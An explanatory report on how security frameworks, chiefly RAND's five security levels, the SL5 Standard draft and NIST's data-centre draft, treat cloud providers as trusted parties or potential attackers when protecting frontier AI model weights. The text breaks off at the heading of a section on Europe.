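# Whether the cloud provider is trusted or treated as an attacker in the security of frontier AI weights

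## What does it mean to trust a cloud provider with model weights?

A small number of companies, usually called labs, develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most labs rent at least some of the computers their models need from cloud providers, companies that own and run data centres. The largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are also called hyperscalers. A lab that rents computers keeps its model weights, its most valuable asset, on machines owned by another company, which often builds competing AI products. Anyone who writes a security plan for the weights has to decide whether the provider helps to guard them or might take them, and published plans differ.

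The asset is the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model does its task well. They hold what the model has learned. A thief would want them because using them takes far less than making them, according to a study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation. Making the weights takes enormous computing power, data and skill. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only far cheaper computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the layout that tells a program how to use the numbers. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

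The thief also escapes the developer's control. A lab that runs its own model can watch how people use it and refuse some requests. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can strip out the safety training as well. The defender has one advantage, which is size. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and smuggling them out unnoticed is harder than smuggling out an idea. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

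### One copy in a rented data centre

Suppose a lab wants to offer a newly trained model to the public from rented machines. It first saves the weights as files in the provider's storage service, which encrypts them so that only someone with the right key can read them. Without the key, a technician who pulls a drive from a rack can't read the weights, and neither can someone who finds the drive in electronic waste. *Picking AI's brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's list of attacks, includes the electronic waste route under physical access.

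When model weights are stored encrypted, protecting the key matters more than protecting the drive. Cloud providers sell key-management services, and a lab that uses its own provider's service leaves the encrypted weights and the key with one company. An engineer with enough authority over both systems could decrypt the weights, and so could an intruder who had taken over that engineer's account. The lab can keep the key elsewhere, but it still has to release the key to a rented machine whenever the model runs.

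Next the files travel across the provider's network to a server. Encryption usually covers this trip too, so staff who maintain the cables and switches see only scrambled traffic. The server then decrypts the weights, which makes them much easier for the provider to reach. The lab often rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. The provider controls the hypervisor, the software that runs beneath the virtual machine and divides up the physical one. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a technical overview of how companies run language models on rented machines, lists the provider, the hypervisor software and rogue administrators among those able to read raw memory and take weights from it.

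The weights move from the server's memory into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) examines this last stage. In common set-ups, the weights cross the link between server and accelerator unencrypted and stay unencrypted in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs. They stay readable in memory because the chip has to read them on every pass through the model, and decrypting them each time would slow it too much.

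While a model is serving requests, the people who could reach its weights include whoever controls the hypervisor, anyone who can access the chip from a neighbouring machine on the same internal network, and a technician with physical access to the server. They have plenty of time, because the weights stay in place through millions of requests. They also have more copies to target, since Jain and colleagues observe that training tends to keep weights in a few tightly managed clusters, while a public service spreads finished copies over many sites. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep the machine's operator out of a running program, reduces the exposure, but Jain and colleagues report that most models run without it, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

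### The trust boundary

Security engineers describe choices like these in terms of a trust boundary, which separates the parties and components a design relies on from those it must withstand. Trusting a party or component in this sense means accepting that the weights are lost if it fails or turns hostile.

Jain and colleagues, for example, draw a trust boundary that does not follow ownership. They put the lab's virtual machine and its software inside the boundary, along with the drivers and firmware of the accelerators the lab rents. The physical hardware, the connections between chips and everyone else's machines fall outside. Their method scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory so that a stolen snapshot makes little sense, but they state that it offers no defence once someone has fully compromised the hypervisor, which the provider runs. The phrase "untrusted hardware" therefore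 describes only part of the design, which protects against a person who taps the provider's wiring but relies on the provider for the software underneath.

A lab can have two different grounds for trusting a provider with its weights. Under the first, trust by contract, the provider could read the weights but promises not to. Auditors inspect its controls, and if it breaks the promise it owes money and loses customers. Companies entrust most of their business data to providers on this basis, which depends on someone noticing a breach and on the penalty outweighing the gain. It suits weights rather poorly on both counts, because copying them leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a court that awards damages cannot undo the copying.

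Trust by design means that the provider could not read the weights even if it tried. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, currently makes a claim of roughly this kind. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can now run Anthropic's Claude models in their own buildings on equipment that AWS installs and manages, and that AWS promises "zero operator access" to the underlying data. The promise covers the customers' data, such as the questions they put to the model, but does not mention the weights, which are now in a building that belongs to neither AWS nor Anthropic.

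AWS also attributes the protection to Nitro, its own system for running servers, so a customer who believes the promise is relying on AWS to have built Nitro as described. In general, trust by design means that customers no longer have to trust the operator's daily conduct, but they still have to trust whoever designed, made and checked the safeguard. How much this helps them depends on whether outsiders can inspect the safeguard and whether the same company makes it and operates the service.

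### Four provider-side attackers

"The provider" covers many people, and those who might misuse the provider's position fall into four groups. Anyone in these groups is a provider-side attacker, meaning someone who reaches the weights through the provider.

- An intruder breaks into the provider's systems from outside. The provider is a victim too, and wants the intruder gone as much as the lab does. IAPS singles out Chinese state-sponsored groups, which have got into critical American networks and stayed there undetected for months or years.
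- A rogue employee uses access that the provider granted for a legitimate job. Security documents use the word insider for a person who abuses access in this way, but they differ on whether it covers only the lab's own staff or the provider's staff as well.
- The provider's management decides, as a company, to look at or copy the weights.
- A state compels the provider, by legal order and perhaps in secret, to hand over data or open a way in.

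Management is worth listing because it has a motive and an opportunity to take weights, though it may seem the least likely of the four, since a hyperscaler caught robbing a customer would put its whole cloud business at risk. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. In the prospectus published before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that these companies may "gain insight" into its business that could shape their own strategies. SpaceX makes the rival model Grok and also rents a whole data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's warning is about business information, and neither article reports an attempt by any provider to take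 weights.

Rogue employees, the provider's management, court orders and intruders need separate treatment because a measure that works well against one can be useless against another. For example, requiring two employees to approve any access to a customer's machine is a strong defence against a lone rogue employee. It does not protect against management, which can instruct both employees, or against a court order, which both would carry out as part of their jobs. Alarms and activity logs help to catch an intruder, but the provider usually runs them and can decide what they record. Financial penalties give management a reason to honour the contract, but they don't bind an intruder, and a provider under a legal order may have to break the contract anyway.

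Technical barriers protect against more of these threats, though not all. If only the lab holds the key to its stored files, none of the four can read those files through the provider, but the copy in the accelerator's memory is as exposed as before. Hardware that locked the provider out of a running machine would protect against the employee, the manager and the court order, because the provider would have no readable copy to give. An intruder working for a powerful state might still defeat the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, cautions that current protections of this type were not built for sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

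### Landlord, operator, licensee

The provider's access to the weights also depends on its arrangement with the lab. A landlord rents machines to the lab, which runs its own software on them. An operator runs the model as a service for its own customers. A licensee has a contractual right to hold the model.

AWS supplies the infrastructure for some Claude deployments and operates others itself. According to Anthropic's product documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic operates that platform and uses AWS infrastructure to run the models, though it may still run them elsewhere for customer workspaces that date from before 18 September 2026. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the whole system on infrastructure it controls. Bedrock also offers many other AI models, and an AWS executive quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* put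 the total at over a hundred. Google sells Claude in the same two ways. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced in October that a version managed by Anthropic had become generally available alongside the one Google manages.

If a cloud provider only rents machines to a lab, its staff have to go underneath or around the lab's software to read the weights. A provider that runs the model itself loads the weights with its own software, which some of its engineers maintain as part of their job. Much of what would be a break-in at a provider that only rents machines is therefore routine maintenance at one that runs the model. A lab that offers its model through the latter has to rely on the provider more heavily, whatever the lab's security policy says about renting machines.

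AWS tells customers that Claude Platform on AWS processes their data "outside the AWS boundary", although according to Anthropic's documentation the processing runs on AWS infrastructure. AWS's wording may predate the September change, but more probably "boundary" here marks which company is responsible for the data, regardless of who owns the building. AWS also states that its certifications and audit reports do not cover the platform, because Anthropic provides it, and leaves customers to make their own checks. A lab therefore can't use a boundary in this sense to determine who could read the memory.

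A licensee is different again, because its licence allows it to hold a copy of the weights. In the best-known example, OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*). A lab with a licensee also has to worry about the licensee's staff, intruders and government, and encryption cannot keep the weights from a company entitled to them.

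A lab that sets out to have its own data centres may still rent computing capacity from another company. Anthropic plans to have its own under the name Anthropic Direct, but according to Forlini's account of the prospectus, outside partners would replace the hyperscaler. They would secure the sites and the power, manage the data centres and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic.

### Trusted, trusted in part, excluded

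Security documents take one of three positions on the provider. Some treat it as trusted, placing the company inside the boundary and counting its guards, staff and systems as part of the defence. Others exclude it, requiring the weights to stay secret even if all four provider-side attackers try to get them. The rest treat it as partly trusted, either relying on it for some things or guarding against only some of the attackers.

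Most of the difficulty lies in partial trust, because it can take many forms. Cryptographers often assume an "honest-but-curious" party, which follows the agreed procedure but reads any data it handles. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a proposal for hiding users' prompts from the cloud that runs the model, assumes this kind of provider and excludes a fully malicious one that departs from the procedure. The assumption covers an engineer who looks at memory, but not managers who secretly replace the software. Partial trust can also mean trusting the provider's executives but guarding against their staff, or trusting both and guarding only against intruders.

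Excluding the provider only prevents it from reading the weights. The provider still owns the machines and can switch them off or give them to someone else. Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists this among the company's risks, because its suppliers need computers for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

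## How do RAND's five security levels treat the cloud provider?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels for weights. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL5 might stop the most capable states on their highest-priority operations. At the lowest levels, the provider's data centre counts as one of the lab's defences, while at the highest, an ordinary commercial cloud would not qualify. The requirements tighten because the outside attackers get stronger, and no level starts from the possibility that the provider itself would steal the weights.

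### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government information security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND had no separate group for cloud companies, although some frontier model developers, such as Google, also run large clouds.

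The researchers used the interviews and the published literature to compile a list of attack vectors, which are ways to reach the weights or at least get closer to them. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that had never become public. The list has 38 vectors in nine categories, which range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins.

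RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by skill, people, time and money. An OC1 attacker is roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, and an OC2 attacker is a more capable person with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 means about ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. OC4 means 100 people with a year and $10 million, and OC5 means 1,000 people with several years and $1 billion. Attackers in the top two classes can also draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

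OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access. RAND describes them as "within the organization" and gives a senior member of the lab's research team as its example, so a technician who works for the cloud provider is not obviously one of them.

The experts estimated how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views varied widely on supply chains, physical access, and recruiting or pressuring people, the categories where a cloud provider matters most.

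Each security level describes what a lab needs to withstand the attacker class with the same number. The researchers generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack that the defence counters, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it. RAND describes the lists as benchmarks, not a standard, so labs are not obliged to follow them.

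### SL1 and SL2: the data centre as a defence

At SL1 a lab keeps its weights mainly on the machines of standard cloud providers. RAND lists this as a physical security measure because those data centres have guards and other barriers. It also expects employees to keep sensitive data internal, and it counts the lab's cloud instances as internal. RAND reasons that a lab with a small security team is more likely to create vulnerabilities than fix them if it writes its own security tools, and that using a modern cloud already gives the lab a good deal of protection.

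SL2 adds a rule that data centres must have guards and admit only authorised people. A lab that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider meets this rule automatically, without asking which of the provider's staff are authorised. The lab must also encrypt the stored weights and hold the keys in a key-management system, such as the Google product RAND gives as an example. SL2 does not prohibit the lab from leaving the keys with the company that stores the encrypted files. The only check on the provider as a company is a general requirement that the lab's security team review all new vendors and that the vendors' standards comply with the lab's own requirements.

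This seems reasonable for the attackers in question. A lone hacker with $10,000 is unlikely to breach a hyperscaler's data centre, and most labs could not guard a building as well. But SL2 leaves out insider threats altogether, so the provider's employees are out of scope along with the lab's own. RAND acknowledges that insiders are one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

### SL3: a separate cloud and vetted suppliers

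SL3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and here the standard cloud stops being good enough. Four of the requirements bear directly on the provider:

- A lab that stores weights in a cloud must use a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which Amazon keeps separate for US government work and other sensitive data, and it rules out standard AWS by name.
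- The machines that hold weights or keys must not be shared with other organisations, as cloud machines commonly are.
- The lab itself or a high-end professional security service must handle physical security, "as opposed to by the building owner".
- Any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach the lab's sensitive material, including the weights, must have security that matches the lab's.

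The dedicated network and unshared machines separate the lab from the provider's other customers, which helps if one of them breaks out of a virtual machine. Amazon's administrators still run GovCloud, so these measures do not separate the lab from the provider.

A hyperscaler often owns the building and arranges the guards. This set-up automatically meets the physical security requirement at SL2, but on a plain reading it fails at SL3 unless the provider's own guards count as a high-end professional service. RAND does not say whether they do. SL3 also requires frequent sweeps of the premises for intruders, for example hourly, and routine sweeps for unauthorised devices. A lab in a rented building would usually have to take the provider's word that these sweeps happened.

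The supplier rule comes closest to treating the provider's employees as insiders. An SL3 lab checks the background of all its employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. Matching that security would seem to require the provider to do the same for any engineer who could read a customer's memory. The rule doesn't specify who would confirm this, and a lab may have little power to inspect a company many times its size.

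SL3 also requires a lab to have two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if every other layer fails completely. This requirement doesn't mention cloud hosting, but it matters there. Suppose a lab counts the encryption of its stored weights as one layer and the isolation of its rented machines as the other, and the provider runs both the key service and the hypervisor. An intruder with enough control over the provider's systems could defeat both layers at once, so they are not independent. If a lab takes the rule seriously, everything its provider runs counts as at most one layer, and the lab needs another that would hold even if the provider failed completely. RAND raises the number of layers to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

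### Does SL3 rule out ordinary cloud hosting?

The SL3 list also includes a flat prohibition: "No third-party service has access to the weights." Cloud hosting is a third-party service, so this could exclude rented machines altogether, depending on what "access" means.

If it means the ability to read the weights, ordinary hosting fails, because the provider can usually read them in memory. GovCloud would fail for the same reason, yet RAND's example of an acceptable cloud at this level is GovCloud. The rule about suppliers whose employees could reach the weights would also make little sense if no such supplier could exist. RAND introduces confidential computing, the hardware remedy, only at SL4.

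If "access" means permission, the list is consistent. The sentence appears among limits on how many people the lab authorises: 100 to run their own code against the weights with capped output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. On this reading, the prohibition covers outside services that the lab lets in, such as a debugging tool that loads the weights. It does not cover a provider that only rents out machines, because the lab never gives that provider permission to read anything. It would cover AWS running Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft, which held OpenAI's unreleased models in 2023.

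This is probably the intended meaning, but it has two awkward results. First, a lab that offers its best model through a provider-run service falls short of SL3 however well it guards its own systems. RAND also considers deployments that another organisation runs on its own premises, and at SL5 it expects such copies to sit inside sealed hardware, but it does not explain how they fit with the prohibition at SL3. Second, the limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are meant to reduce the number who could steal the weights, but they exclude a provider's engineers who could read the memory without permission.

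### SL4 and SL5: a separate room, then a sealed box

At SL4, the attackers are leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The weights may exist only in protected set-ups, which can be as small as one device or as large as a data centre. Each set-up is physically separate from the outside world and has only a few closely managed connections to it. RAND suspects that a standard cloud provider cannot offer this, although "a more boutique service" might. It considers any cloud arrangement insufficiently secure unless the lab's hardware has at least a separate room.

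The lab must also use hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit the data that leaves the set-up each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent. It needs controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the top tier of the US government's security programme for cloud services. It must also have the code in its hardware audited, which on rented machines would need the cooperation of the provider and the chip makers. RAND identifies network cards and GPUs as a large gap.

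Among the SL4 measures, confidential computing does the most to limit trust in the provider. It runs the model inside a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment. RAND requires this area to resist physical attack, which the GPU versions did not do in 2024. The area must also generate the key to the weights itself, never release it, and run only audited code that returns only the model's answers.

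Hardware that met all three conditions and worked as designed would also shut out the provider's technicians and managers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. But RAND includes it as a defence against foreign states, with the qualifier "when available". A lab could therefore meet the rest of SL4 while the machine's operator could still read the weights.

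SL4 also strengthens the prohibition on third parties, who may never have access to the weights or to the protected set-up. If the set-up is a room in a provider's building, the provider's technicians, who replace failed parts, are third parties. Either the lab's own staff would have to maintain the machines, or the provider's technicians would have to work under the lab's rules and vetting. A boutique service might work this way, but RAND does not say.

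At this level, RAND also calls for scrutiny of investors, in case they press the lab to weaken its security. The wording would cover Anthropic's investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. RAND may not have had them in mind, though, because the guidelines it recommends for this scrutiny concern foreign ownership.

SL5 allows two kinds of isolation. A lab can keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave each month in any form. It can also seal them inside a tamper-proof device that runs the model but cannot output the weights. The device would be a variant of the hardware security module, a box that protects cryptographic keys. RAND expects services for the public to need the sealed device and knew of no working example in 2024. In principle a provider could house such devices, because tamper-proofing reduces the need to trust the facility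 they are in.

The other SL5 requirements would be hard for a commercial cloud to meet as it normally operates. Protection must equal what the US government requires for Top Secret information held in special compartments. All software and hardware must come from the lab or an extremely reliable source, and RAND suggests that the national security community judge both. Nobody may work on the system alone.

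There must also be no backup way to recover a lost key. This would remove what RAND calls "break glass" access, the emergency or compliance access that operations staff, legal departments or law enforcement sometimes hold. RAND was particularly worried about this access because it bypasses most other defences. A provider without a recovery key could not be forced to use one or hand it over.

RAND judged that no lab could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The experts disagreed far more about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 list was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

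### Where the provider fits among the 38 attacks

RAND's 38 attack vectors cover the compromise of a cloud provider only as part of a broader supply chain vector, "services and equipment the organization uses", which also includes printers, USB devices and the wiring in the walls. RAND's examples there include ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that allowed attackers to take over customers' accounts, and Storm-0558, in which intruders used a stolen key to forge logins to Microsoft's email service. Many of the other cloud incidents in RAND's appendix are customers' own mistakes, such as AWS storage left open to the public.

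A provider could equally count as a vendor with access to information, a separate vector with lower scores. The table gives RAND's scores for the vectors closest to the four provider-side attackers. The matches are approximate, and RAND did not make them.

| Vector | Closest provider-side attacker | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | Intruder | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
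| Vendors with access to information | Intruder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | Rogue employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Management | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | Management or a state | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | A state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A crime syndicate's chance of success ranges from 20–40 per cent to 60–80 per cent, depending on the vector. The scores cover suppliers of every kind, assume a lab with only basic security, and count any step that helps towards a theft, so neither figure is an estimate of the odds of breaking into Amazon or Google. Services and equipment probably score high largely because a lab has many suppliers and an attacker can pick the weakest.

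RAND lists no separate attack vector for the cloud provider's management. In the vector it calls organisational leverage, an attacker gains a financial or legal hold over a lab, perhaps through an investment, and uses it to get access. RAND imagines an investor who promotes a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, for instance because the lab starts to use its software. A cloud company that both invests in a lab and hosts its models already has a financial hold and legitimate access, without any deception. RAND also cites a different, real case, in which the US Justice Department accused the Chinese company Huawei of using ordinary business with American firms to steal trade secrets.

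Organisationally approved access means that some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate, often in secret and sometimes for money. RAND's example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used under court authorisation to monitor internet traffic around 2000. The example fits the definition badly, because a company that obeys a court order has not sold anything or chosen to help. RAND addresses compulsion more directly in its introduction to supply chain attacks, where it briefly notes that governments may compel suppliers by law or reach secret agreements with them, but it does not score legal compulsion separately. If approved access is the nearest match, a standard operation by a capable state has a 40–60 per cent chance of success, and a top-priority one more than 80 per cent.

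RAND's own rule puts defences against approved access at SL3, since OC3 attackers score 2 for that kind of attack. But RAND's clearest measure against disloyal leaders comes at SL4, where employees learn how to report illegitimate access to someone outside the lab, such as the FBI, if a senior lab official is involved. A cloud provider's employee who saw the same thing would have no such instructions unless the provider had written its own.

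### When the attacker is the lab's own government

RAND's example of a military takeover is Myanmar, where the army sent armed soldiers to break into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. The soldiers held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND scores this attack vector only 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5 because the scores allow for whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead. The researchers expect a raid to carry enormous costs and provoke severe retaliation, though they do not think it would be hard for an army.

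That reasoning works for a foreign army but much less well for Myanmar, where the soldiers belonged to the country's own forces and no other state had been attacked. RAND acknowledges in a caveat that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign nation is trying to take the weights covertly. It says labs in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home will have "a significantly harder time" than the analysis implies.

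The caveat matters most at the upper levels, though it does not change any score or requirement. At SL4 and SL5, RAND relies on the lab's own government to recommend hardware and software, investigate suspicious executives, and help vet staff, so RAND treats that government as trusted. If the government wanted the weights, the lab would be taking security advice from its attacker, and several of the defences would give the attacker a way in. When an American lab rents from an American cloud, the US government also has legal power over both companies, so it would not need to steal the weights covertly if the law let it order them handed over.

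### The 2026 report on algorithmic insights

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It draws on a workshop and written contributions from 20 experts, identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the weight levels, so the 2024 requirements for a provider that stores weights still apply. A lab may aim for different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights.

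The main difference is how a lab limits the damage from any one leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely chiefly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people and systems hold all of it. They call for assurance about suppliers starting at ISL3, and for compartmentalised supply chains at ISL4 and ISL5. A lab that rents from a hyperscaler would presumably have to avoid keeping its code, documents, messages and training runs all with one company. The weight levels contain no rule about spreading assets between providers.

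A cloud provider might want a customer's weights for the methods behind them as well as for the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of those methods. They add that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to act on it. They are writing about adversaries in general, but a hyperscaler that builds its own models has all three. It could use a competitor's methods in its own next model with little risk that anyone would notice, whereas it could hardly sell the competitor's model openly.

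## What do newer security standards ask of the company that runs the data centre?

RAND's levels describe what a lab should achieve, and the lab must work out what that requires of the data centre's operator. Later documents come closer to setting rules for the data centre itself. Some instruct the operator, and others tell the lab to vet the operator as it would any supplier. They cover intruders and disloyal staff but barely address the operator's management or governments that could give it orders. The strictest, however, calls for chips that would shut out the operator no matter who was giving it instructions.

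### The SL5 Standard and the missing landlord

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn RAND's top security level into something a lab could build. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, this would take unprecedented coordination among many parties, including hyperscalers. The task force includes data centre operators, who were not a separate group among RAND's interviewees. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chief of Fluidstack, which supplies computing capacity for AI, and a former security chief of Google Cloud, though neither necessarily endorses it.

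The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for a special setting. The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families, such as physical protection, personnel and supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that take years to prepare, so a rule may be missing because it can wait. But the choice of who owns the building seems to belong on the list, because a lab can't easily undo a long lease.

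The controls address "the organization", the catalogue's usual term, and none mentions a cloud provider. This organisation holds the models, screens the staff and certifies the site. Its own chief security officer or site security manager approves the secure rooms, called Red Zones, which follow US intelligence agencies' specifications for rooms that hold classified material. The most natural reading is that the organisation is a lab that runs its own facility.

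The main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research. The protected network has no outside connections, so it can't serve the public. That excludes the rented machines labs use to sell access to their models, which is where providers handle the most copies of the weights.

If a lab did build an SL5 site in someone else's data centre, the operator would count as a supplier, and several controls would affect it:

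- Only people with the top clearance on a five-step scale, which the lab itself grants, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a cleared escort throughout, and the lab logs what they do.
- The lab must write its security requirements into contracts for systems and services, along with who is responsible for what.
- It must keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, assess them all continuously, and make sure that the same terms bind their subcontractors.
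- Outside developers who work on critical components must pass the lab's screening and receive a place on its clearance scale.

The escort rule partly answers a question RAND left open about how a provider's technicians could repair machines in a room that third parties may not enter. They can go in with an escort, but this would be a heavy burden at scale. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware in the newest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A lab would probably end up clearing the provider's repair crew instead. The technicians would then have to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, sit for interviews, undergo new checks every 13 months and accept restrictions after they leave the job. The provider would have to let a customer investigate its employees this closely.

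The supplier controls protect less well against the provider as a company. For most of them, Thiergart and colleagues refer to NIST's general guide on supply chains, and their additions mostly concern hardware, so the controls suit chip makers better than data centre providers. A lab can test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, as the draft requires, but it has no comparable test of whether a provider's managers are honest.

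### Why the accelerator should be able to refuse the host

The controls on accelerators don't mention operators either, but they would limit an operator far more than the supplier rules would. An accelerator gets its jobs from a host, an ordinary computer that can normally read the accelerator's memory directly, so anyone who controls the host can copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to be a separate security domain, so that the chip controls which parts of its memory the host can reach. The host must not be able to override this, even with full administrator rights.

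In this design, the weights reach the accelerator encrypted, and the chip keeps the keys in a store that the host can't read. The chip cuts off the host's access to the memory, then decrypts the weights and computes with them. Before it restores the host's access, it encrypts any data that has to leave. Data passing between accelerators also stays encrypted. Before the lab sends anything, the chip proves its identity and which firmware it is running, and the lab can check this proof without trusting the host.

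Thiergart and colleagues recommend these features because the host may be compromised, or someone may tap the wiring or physically attack the hardware. They are mainly concerned about foreign states. But a chip that blocks the host would also block the operator's own engineers, so the lab would not need to judge the operator's honesty, as it must when it vets a supplier.

Under this design the host still schedules the work, so a hostile host could combine operations that are each permitted to leak the weights a little at a time. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest either firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order or larger bundles of operations checked in advance.

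The other way in is through the chip's manufacturer. The accelerator accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and a change to the firmware could switch off every other protection. When a lab rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider, the manufacturer and the operator are at least different companies. But Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and AWS designs one called Trainium. A lab that rents those would be relying on protections designed by the company they are meant to keep out.

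Commercial chips did not meet the requirements when the draft appeared. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation still depended on protections in the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge labs to press chip makers during the design phase, because such features take years to develop.

Their open questions don't include whether to trust an outside operator, but several would be harder to answer in a rented building:

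- They ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough without the government's help. In a rented site, the vetting would have to extend to another company's staff.
- They doubt whether a site that certifies itself offers real assurance compared with government accreditation. With a landlord involved, the certifying officer would work either for the lab, which may not see everything, or for the landlord, which would be vouching for itself.
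- They have not decided whether weights need a separate rack, room or building, or how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression. If a rack is enough, a lab could rent part of a shared hall. If it takes a building, the provider would have to dedicate one to the lab.

The SL5 team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. These prototypes may provide some answers.

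### NIST's draft: instructions for the operator

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's analysis in July 2026 as the initial public draft of SP 800-239 and took comments until 25 September. The guidance is voluntary for private companies. The draft covers the computing environment inside an AI data centre and compares it with that of a scientific supercomputer. It leaves out much of what a lab would want to know about the company that runs its data centre, because a separate effort will cover the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the people who operate the facility.

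Most of the recommendations are about how the data centre's operators should defend it. Operators should protect the gateway through which users reach the models, log activity, require human approval for critical actions, and verify identity afresh for every request. Guo and Tomlinson do recognise that the parties may not trust one another. They describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma", in which users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms from sabotage, and operators want to protect the data centre from malicious code and hostile tenants. They do not specify who might attack the model owners.

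Guo and Tomlinson also treat insiders as a critical risk, including "trusted employees, contractors, or administrators" who might steal models. They don't say whose employees they mean, but in a document about data centres these must include the operator's. They treat the operator itself as a party to shut out only when they discuss confidential computing, which they write protects data from "AI data center operators, operating systems, and hackers". That seems to cover management as well as staff. They recommend confidential computing in general terms, without setting a threshold at which a data centre must use it, and they do not discuss legal orders.

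Two pieces of Guo and Tomlinson's advice are in tension. Because a tenant may be an attacker, they recommend logging users' queries and the models' answers, and monitoring how tenants use data and models. But the more an operator can see of its tenants, the more a rogue administrator can see too. Hardware that hides a lab's memory from the operator would also hide a malicious tenant's. Guo and Tomlinson hope for a balance between security, privacy and performance, but they don't work out which should give way.

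### Europe: a platform that protects and a lab that promises

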